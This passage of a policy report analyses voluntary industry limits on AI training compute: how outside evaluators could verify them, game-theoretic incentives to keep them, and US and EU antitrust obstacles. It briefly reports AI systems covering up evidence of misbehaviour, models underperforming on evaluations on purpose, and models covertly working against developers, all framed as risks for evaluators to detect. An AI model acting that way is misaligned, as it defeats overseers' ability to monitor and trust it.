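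Companies would have strong reasons to pressure the assessors and to present their own work favourably. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined developer would find hard to game. He also accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework for California's law and another for its real decisions. AI Futures Project adds that a hostile government could use biased assessments to punish a particular company, which would be harder under compute rules that apply equally to everyone.

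### How the measures compare

The ratings below are judgements, since the industry has not tried any of these measures as a shared limit. They assume that outside auditors have enough access to check what companies report.

| Quantity | Ease of counting | Closeness to risk | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High once companies agree on what to include; they can calculate it before a run | Low; misses better methods and how companies use a model | Medium; large runs are hard to hide, but companies can move work outside the count |
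| Shares of compute | Medium; auditors have to classify all of a company's work | Medium; covers all research, but the total can keep growing | Medium; companies can pass off research as safety work or customer service |
| Waiting period | High for the days, lower for what research the ban covers | Medium; matters most if AI speeds up research a lot | Low if companies define the start date and exceptions themselves |
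| Perplexity | High within one company, low between companies | Low to medium; reflects better pretraining but not later training | Medium to low; companies can shift learning to later stages |
| Capability index | Medium; needs new tests, and the score comes only after training | Medium to high; covers all stages of training, but not safety precautions | Medium to low; models can underperform on purpose |
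| Assessed risk | Low; depends on expert judgement | High if the assessors are right | Low unless the assessors are independent and well informed |

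## Checking that a company keeps to its limit

Companies would probably accept a shared limit only if they could check each other's figures or trust someone else to do it. For a limit on training compute, the checker has to trace a published total back to the chips that did the work. In the earlier example, that means tracing 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP back to 10,000 H100 chips running for 35 days.

### From the chips to the published total

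An assessor can start with the invoice for the chips, or with the contract if the company rents them from a cloud provider. The seller or cloud provider has its own copy. The assessor can use this record to calculate an upper bound on the company's training compute. At peak speed for a whole year, 10,000 H100s would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company with no other chips can't have done a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. But at a realistic 40% utilisation, it could have done ten runs like the example, or none if it used the chips to serve customers.

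Electricity use can help an assessor work out when a training run took place. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and about twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so the example run would take about 14 megawatts. The utility company has its own meter readings, which an assessor can use to see when the chips were busy. Serving customers also takes power, though, so the assessor can't tell training from inference by total consumption alone.

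The assessor needs the company's internal records for that. The logs of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, record which job used which chips and for how long. The entries for the example run should add up to 8.4 million chip-hours, which the assessor can compare with the invoices and meter readings. The training logs record how many tokens the model processed at each step. With those logs and the number of active parameters, the assessor can do the model-based count and check whether the two totals agree.

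The company can't easily alter another firm's invoices or meter readings, but these don't show what the chips were doing. Its internal logs show this, but because the company produces them, an assessor has to know how well it protects them. According to its *Updates*, the evaluator METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools for observing them as security-critical infrastructure.

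The last link is the company's statement, which may be a single number. An assessor who sees only this number can't check any of the steps behind it.

### Self-reports and whistleblowers

Even an accurate statement can leave out what matters most. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

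METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A growth limit would produce similar borderline cases. Suppose a company reports growth of 1.97× under a limit of 2×. If its estimate has a 30% margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.4× to 2.6×, but the public would read only that the company had complied.

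A deliberately false total would be harder to keep secret, because the engineers who run the cluster know roughly how large the training run was. AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers, and legal protection for them, might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. A voluntary agreement carries no such penalties. California's frontier AI law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but exceeding a privately agreed limit might be neither. The signatories could write whistleblower protection into their employment contracts and let staff talk to the auditor without a manager present.

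### The access that evaluators have received

An outside auditor usually gets access to answer a particular question, but an embedded evaluator stays in the company and can follow up on anything that looks odd. In September Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. He wanted them to report incidents, check that companies follow their safety practices and commitments, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

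Anthropic gave the first details a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

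Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that, if the stakes justify it, the company generally tries to share such details after internal approval. METR's team works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues can't see the team's work.

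Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the third, which is the highest. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

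OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks the evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and saved copies of models. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

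Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter as thezvi, considers all four good choices in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. It might satisfy the September White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but it gives evaluators access only for selected projects, not employee-level access. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, but hopes that the pilot will lead towards it.

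The published terms support his main point. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and may set its own priorities, but only for that run and within the agreed access. An employee on a safety team could also ask about the next run. It is less clear that OpenAI is retreating, since it describes these agreements as a first phase.

According to thezvi, companies across the industry are holding back full access because even a well-meaning one has intellectual property to protect, which makes such access expensive and annoying to provide. This applies to Anthropic too, although its terms for METR are much closer to the promise.

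Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern. This makes both companies' arrangements less independent than bank supervision, since banks don't choose their government supervisors. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it. Under an industry-wide agreement, the signatories could go further by choosing the evaluators together and paying them from a common fund.

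### Whether an evaluator could confirm a compute total

So far, evaluators have mostly checked safety practices. The reviews METR lists for the two companies cover risk reports, tests of models before release and the monitoring of AI agents. OpenAI says its first embedded assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Confirming a company's compute total would be more like accounting.

METR has already done something close to this kind of check once, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a project separate from the embedded team. Anthropic gave METR confidential internal data, including the training compute used in different areas. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR's published assessment confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up.

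This is encouraging for a growth limit, but METR used the figures to explain a trend, which requires less precision than certifying that one run stayed below a limit. If every figure were 20% too low, the calculated growth rate would still be correct, but a run reported as below a limit set in FLOP could have exceeded it. A certifier would have to compare the company's figures with its scheduler logs and invoices.

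The restriction on architecture is also a problem, because the model-based count needs the number of active parameters, and METR would probably need special approval under Anthropic's terms to see it. METR could use the hardware-based count instead if it had independent measurements of utilisation. An agreement could solve this by giving evaluators the parameter count under strict confidentiality, without the rest of the design.

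The evaluator would also need to be able to publish the result. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. The evaluator could publish only whether the run was below the limit, which counting rule it had used and whether it had seen everything it asked for. Rivals would learn very little about the company's methods from this, but they would have to trust the evaluator.

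METR's assessment shows how much trust such checks can require. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's redactions force the public to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In comments reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

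Checking a compute total should require less trust than checking a judgement about risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are already discussing verification and audits when there is often nothing definite to verify. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. With an agreed counting rule, "this run used less than 10²⁷ FLOP" is a definite claim, and two competent evaluators with the same records should reach nearly the same answer. In this respect, embedded evaluators would find it easier to confirm a compute limit than to confirm the safety practices they now spend their time on.

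### Confirming a delay

A promise to delay training is harder to check. Anthropic has reported holding back some of its own training for safety reasons, but the general public can't confirm this. People can see when a model comes out, but they don't know when its training began or when the company had planned to begin.

An evaluator inside the company could do better by checking scheduler logs, which would show when the run started and what the chips did before that. To establish that the run started later than planned, the evaluator would also need a schedule that the company wrote before it announced the delay. Without one, the evaluator might be unable to tell a delay made for safety from one caused by a late delivery of chips or a bug in the code.

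The Indian Express reports that METR, an outside organization, identified three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. These dates would help an assessor check a waiting period that begins when training ends, but the assessor couldn't tell from them whether any of the three models would otherwise have been ready sooner.

So the objection is a good reason not to take an announced delay on trust, but it is a weaker objection to compute limits. An evaluator checking a limit only has to establish what the company did, while one checking a delay must also establish what the company would have done otherwise. An agreement about delays could make this easier to establish by having companies give the evaluator their training schedules in advance.

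### Reports from cloud providers

A cloud provider could report a developer's chip-hours directly to the evaluator, as a bank confirms a company's balance to its auditor. The provider already measures use to bill for it, and its report would give the evaluator a figure from outside the developer. If the developer rented from several providers, the evaluator could add up their reports and compare the total with the scheduler logs.

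Asking a cloud provider about a developer's compute use would work best if the developer rents all its chips. Google and Meta run much of their training in their own data centres, so there is no outside provider to ask about it. Some providers also have a stake in their customers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a signatory might want an auditor to check the provider's meters as well. A provider also normally knows how many chips a customer used and when, but not how many FLOP of training the chips performed.

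In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers export controls, proposed reporting requirements for companies that develop advanced models or have large computing clusters. The proposal relied on an executive order by President Biden that is no longer in force, so a voluntary agreement would have to require reporting by contract. Developers could let their computing providers share usage records with the evaluator, which would probably be the cheapest improvement on self-reporting.

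### Verification in the hardware

All of these methods rely at some point on records that people keep. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed getting some of the evidence from the chips themselves. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) His scheme has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the parameters, and it doesn't reveal them.
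2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model. Inspectors check that the fingerprints match this record, then repeat short pieces of the training to confirm that they produce the saved results.
3. Governments keep track of who owns the advanced chips, so that inspectors know which ones to examine.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a training run used 1% of a country's chips and left a fingerprint on each chip it used, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding no fingerprint from that run. They would still have to explain every fingerprint they found, so the scheme needs the training records.

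Baker and colleagues (2025) have since described six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually use these layers to verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested.

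The separate devices would suit an agreement that starts soon better, because operators could attach them to chips already in use. Features built into chips would take years to reach most data centres. Both would need testing by people trying to break them before anyone relied on them to enforce a limit.

### Rival companies and rival states

A few American companies could probably check that they were all keeping to a shared limit without special hardware. They could let the same evaluator apply the same counting rule at each company, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The evaluator would compare invoices and cloud reports with the scheduler and training logs, interview staff in private and publish whether each run complied. If a company refused access to some of its records, the others would find out. These are established auditing techniques, although no group of AI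 companies has applied them to a shared compute limit. How quickly the evaluator could find a breach would affect whether companies had a reason to comply.

The United States and China would demand much more. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept a certificate from an American nonprofit that an American company chose, and the US government is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors browse the systems of its leading developers. Each government would need evidence that it could test for itself without learning the other's secrets, which Shavit's scheme and the separate monitoring devices are meant to provide. Each would also have to be confident that the devices were not a means of spying. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes inspectors from both countries, so both governments would need this confidence from the start.

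Each government would also want to know where the other's chips are, because even a perfect count in the declared data centres would miss chips elsewhere. Locating all the chips would be a large task even for friendly countries. Epoch AI estimates that just five American developers were using computing capacity equivalent to about six million H100s at the end of 2025.

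## Incentives to keep a shared limit, and antitrust law

Even with good checks on compliance, a voluntary limit lasts only if each company expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe that decision simply.

### The choice between keeping and breaking a limit

Suppose two companies have agreed on a growth limit. In each period, each company either keeps to it or secretly trains a larger model. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to them, with company A's payoff first.

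| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the limit in both cases, and B faces the same choice. If they play only once, both break the limit and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping it. In 2026, Axios described the AI companies' position as this kind of problem, a prisoner's dilemma.

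Companies that expect to compete for years also have to consider how their rivals will respond. Let *d* be the weight a company gives the next period relative to the present one, somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose B takes *k* periods to detect a breach and then races for good. If A always keeps the limit, its total payoff is:

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + ... = 3 / (1 − *d*)

If A breaks the limit, it gets 5 in each of the first *k* periods and 1 in every period after that:

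(5 − 4*d*ᵏ) / (1 − *d*)

Keeping the limit is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*ᵏ, which means:

*d*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

In other words, when deciding whether to break the limit, a company must value the first period after detection at least half as much as the present. If each period is a month and *d* is 0.95, the agreement holds as long as rivals detect a breach within 13 months. If *d* is 0.9, they have only six. With *d* still 0.9, the companies would keep the limit under quarterly checks (0.9³ = 0.73) but break it under yearly checks (0.9¹² = 0.28).

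The weight *d* depends on how long a company expects the agreement to matter, as well as on its patience. If it thinks there is a 10% chance each month that someone will win the race outright, after which the agreement no longer matters, its *d* can't be above 0.9. If the reward for breaking the limit rises from 5 to 9, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.75, and at a *d* of 0.95 the time allowed for detection falls from 13 months to five. Companies that expect AI to start improving itself rapidly would probably have a lower *d* and expect a larger reward, so a limit would be hardest to keep when its supporters most wanted one.

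### Where the simple game misleads

The calculation assumes that a company loses its advantage as soon as its rivals find out, but in practice it still has the larger model. If this lets it get 2 per period after detection instead of 1, the condition rises to 0.67, and rivals have seven months instead of 13. The agreement could require the company to stop using the model, but that would require cooperation from a company that had just cheated.

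With more than two companies, it is harder to punish only the one that broke the limit. If one of five breaks it and the other four respond by racing, the four also hurt each other, so they may prefer to overlook a small breach. There are also more companies that could break the limit. If each of the five independently has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them comply is 77%.

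The companies' positions also differ. A follower that is losing customers might value the limit at 1.5 per period instead of 3. Its condition would then be *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.875. At a *d* of 0.95, that leaves only two months to catch it breaking the limit. A company about to run out of money may care little about next year. An agreement could therefore fail because of the members that benefit least, even if its terms are generous to the leaders.

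AI Futures Project is cautiously hopeful about repeated interaction. It suggests that if every company trusted the same outside risk assessments, they could reduce risk step by step, each responding to the others. But it calls such an arrangement very fragile, because any frontier company could leave and restart the race.

### Fear of a shared accident

The payoffs also leave out the main reason for having a limit, which is the risk of an accident that would hurt both companies. Suppose each company counts this risk as a loss of 3 if either of them races. If B keeps the limit, A now gets 5 − 3 = 2 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −3 by holding back. A therefore does best by doing whatever B does. With these payoffs, any loss greater than 2 has this effect.

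Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Each company will keep the limit without the threat of punishment if it is confident that the other will too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites some evidence that AI companies are in this position. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would carry on even if it were certain that its rivals would pause. But it is easy to give Hassabis's answer when nobody can guarantee that every competitor would pause.

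In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If the risk is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. When they can see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of those decisions too slowly, both may never stop, because neither expects the other to respond in time, and in that case disaster is certain.

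A firm also won't stop if it doesn't trust its rival enough, that is, if it thinks the rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make things worse, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may wait for that before stopping itself. Going first makes sense again only if detection becomes faster still. A growth limit with a fixed start date would help, because nobody has to go first.

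A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), resembles a growth limit more closely because the firms can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster rises as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of it. When that risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, only pacing is stable, with the leader stopping at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waiting while the follower races to catch up. An industry-wide compute limit would have a similar effect.

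Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is the same problem as a large *k*. Both models have just two firms, which care only about profit. Firms that also cared about harm to others would pace more readily.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion, using a model in which competitors race to AGI however large the shared catastrophe would be. The example above shows how this can happen. If B races, A suffers the loss of 3 whether or not it races too, so raising the loss to 300 wouldn't change A's decision. Fear of an accident therefore gives a company a reason to hold back only if it expects its rivals to hold back too.

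*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain and ignore that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company that holds back also makes others more likely to hold back, which neither example here accounts for.

### What rivals know about each other

An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models how the number of competitors affects the danger. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so any team can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

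A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team wins with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is then more dangerous by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

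The table shows the probability of disaster according to the paper's formulas with *µ* = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity generally make disaster more likely here. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

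Knowing how close rivals are can also increase the danger, which seems to conflict with the need for transparency in the other models. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later study of the same kind of race, finds that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn they are close. This is another reason for evaluators of a compute agreement to publish only whether each company complied, and not how good its unreleased AI models are.

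The race model also suggests that an industry-wide limit could make companies less careful about safety. The limit would let followers catch up, and a leader with a small advantage has more reason to save time on safety. However, companies in the model can't make agreements, which Armstrong and colleagues mention as a possible way out of a dangerous race. A compute limit could come with minimum safety standards to keep companies from rushing their safety work.

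### Developers outside the agreement

Developers that haven't signed the agreement can train models of any size without breaking a promise, and competition from them makes the limit less valuable to signatories. If that competition reduced the payoff for keeping the limit from 3 to 2 and changed nothing else, the threshold in the condition would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and signatories would need to detect breaches much sooner.

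American discussions of outsiders mostly concern China. In summer 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that the United States was about four to eight months ahead of China in raw capabilities. The group thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, because much of China's progress depended on American models and algorithms. It considered this enough time to reduce risk substantially, and said the United States could speed up again if China was about to take the lead.

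A growth limit would shrink the American lead more slowly than a halt would. If the limit slowed American progress by a third and Chinese developers kept the pace assumed in that estimate, they would catch up in about three years. This figure is rough and may be too high, because American companies would keep producing better models for Chinese companies to distil.

Others think any slowdown is a mistake. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and other influential figures in Silicon Valley responded to Amodei's September essay by arguing that a slowdown would let less cautious adversaries catch up. Berkowitz adds that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei partly agrees with the critics, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, and that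 going further would create a significant risk to national security.

Sacks, Amodei and AI Futures Project disagree more about how to use the American lead than about the facts. Sacks wants to keep it, whereas Amodei and AI Futures Project would give up part of it for safety. AI Futures Project also argues that racing may not preserve the lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. Slower development with much better security could leave the United States further ahead.

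A voluntary agreement would need a clause for when a developer outside it, such as a Chinese company, starts to catch up. If each signatory could decide for itself that Chinese progress justified an exception, the one that most wanted a larger training run would probably be the first to do so. The companies could instead let the limit rise for everyone when an agreed assessor finds that an outsider is no more than, say, three months behind them.

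Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make a shared limit harder to keep. Once a developer outside the agreement publishes a strong one, customers can switch to it and signatories can't get it withdrawn. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers worry about Chinese open-weight models closing the gap and spreading advanced capabilities beyond any government's control. A growth limit can't prevent this, but it makes it worse only if signatories fall behind what outsiders would have published anyway.

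New companies are a slower threat, because they have to raise money, hire researchers and obtain chips before they can exceed the limit. The agreement could still encourage people to start them. An investor who wanted a larger training run could fund a company that hadn't signed, and researchers frustrated by the limit could join it. Signatories might ask chip sellers and cloud providers not to supply such companies, but a joint boycott would add to the signatories' legal problems.

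### Whether a shared limit would be legal

Economists use the same repeated game to explain how price-fixing cartels survive. The members agree to limit competition, watch each other for cheating and threaten to resume competing if anyone cheats. A compute agreement would depend on the same behaviour, which helps explain why antitrust lawyers are wary of it.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains the two ways courts judge restraints. Some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and plain restrictions on output, are illegal per se, which means a court doesn't examine their actual effects. For others, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

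The court's choice of legal test would probably decide the case. A shared growth limit is a collective slowdown, and Holland & Knight, a law firm, expects a court to view a collective slowdown very differently from joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. The companies could argue that the limit restricts an input to research and leaves them free to serve as many customers as they like, but they would still have agreed not to build better products as quickly as they could.

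Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports two opinions on this argument. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warns that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the companies should have emphasised developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect. A compute limit would be hard to present this way because its only effect is to slow development.

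The Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* is a serious obstacle to a shared limit. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor and dangerous engineering. The Court rejected this defence. It held that under the rule of reason, judges ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and that an industry can't justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Supporters of pacing make a similar argument when they say that competition forces AI companies to move too fast.

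A limit on only the largest training runs would be narrower than the engineers' ban, which covered simple and complicated projects alike, but the Court's main reason for its ruling did not depend on the ban's breadth. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one contributor says the ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Another thinks the rule of reason can deal with legitimate cooperation, but points out that companies have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

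European law is no more permissive. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. AI companies that agreed to limit compute would therefore have to show that consumers benefit from slower progress.

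Clubic cites a similar European case. Several carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could argue that a compute limit is meant to give the public more protection, whereas the carmakers agreed to provide less. In both cases, though, competitors promise each other not to develop their technology as far as they could.

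### Ways to get permission

A company can avoid most of these problems by setting its own limit, because section 1 applies only to agreements. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that each company may pace its own models, whereas a coordinated slowdown raises greater concerns. But a company acting alone would have no assurance that its rivals would do the same. If it announced that it would stay within the limit only as long as they did, it would come closer to proposing an agreement.

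An informal government request to adopt a shared limit would not by itself protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The Defense Production Act does provide an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, but officials would have to decide that a compute limit qualifies.

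Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. To request one, they would have to define the limit precisely, including who may join and what information they exchange. The department could still change its mind. Mondaq notes that agency guidance governs only the agencies' own discretion, although courts may find it persuasive in cases brought by states and private parties. A competitor or customer could therefore still sue.

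Only a new exemption passed by Congress could remove this antitrust risk, because existing law offers partial protection at best. Holland & Knight points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects certain joint research and production, but a growth limit restricts the research that companies do separately. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors opposed a new exemption and preferred guidance, partly because agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

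Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, believes that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI appears to agree. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also didn't want to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. Amodei, by contrast, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations.

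Separating safety work from a shared limit resolves much of this disagreement. Companies that warn each other about a security flaw are exchanging technical information, whereas setting a compute limit requires them to discuss their training plans and investment, which Mondaq places closer to competitively sensitive information. Using an evaluator as an intermediary would help because the companies wouldn't have to show each other their figures, but they would still be agreeing on a maximum.

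### What US officials have said

American officials have so far offered companies meetings and possible guidance, but no permission to slow down together. On 15 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The FTC enforces antitrust law together with the Justice Department, whose antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, was more open two days later. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports him saying that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators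 for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Woodward said the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to break antitrust law. An update could cover sharing information about dangerous AI behaviour. It would be much less useful for a growth limit, because the 2014 guidance deals with technical warnings, not with how much companies produce or how fast they develop their products.

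More general guidance is also missing. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began collecting comments on a replacement in February 2026 (AI Central, *The “Safety” Cartel*). They were still working on it in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). The Justice Department issued a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as guidance on how companies should use the technology and comply with existing law.

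The White House accord of September comes closest to official encouragement of a shared limit. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, which gives them a forum to discuss a limit. The accord's four layers of control concern monitoring, audits and board oversight, and none limits how fast a company may develop its models.

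### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Ferguson objected mainly that AI companies were asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers. Others share this objection. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

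Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the White House accord into law, smaller companies and open-weight developers would bear most of the cost of catching up, because the signatories already have safety teams and outside evaluators.

This criticism is stronger against general safety rules than against a compute limit. A compute limit wouldn't require a company that trains far below the frontier to change its plans or pay for an audit. An industry-wide limit would even help followers. But separate baselines would protect the leaders, and so would a rule that let existing members decide who may join.

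Any shared limit would also save the leading companies money. Training compute is one of their largest costs, and each spends so much on it partly because its rivals do. If they all agreed to spend less, none would lose ground to the others. A company with no interest in safety might therefore be happy to sign, so signing is weak evidence of good intentions. The agreement could reduce this incentive by requiring signatories to spend the savings on safety research that they publish.

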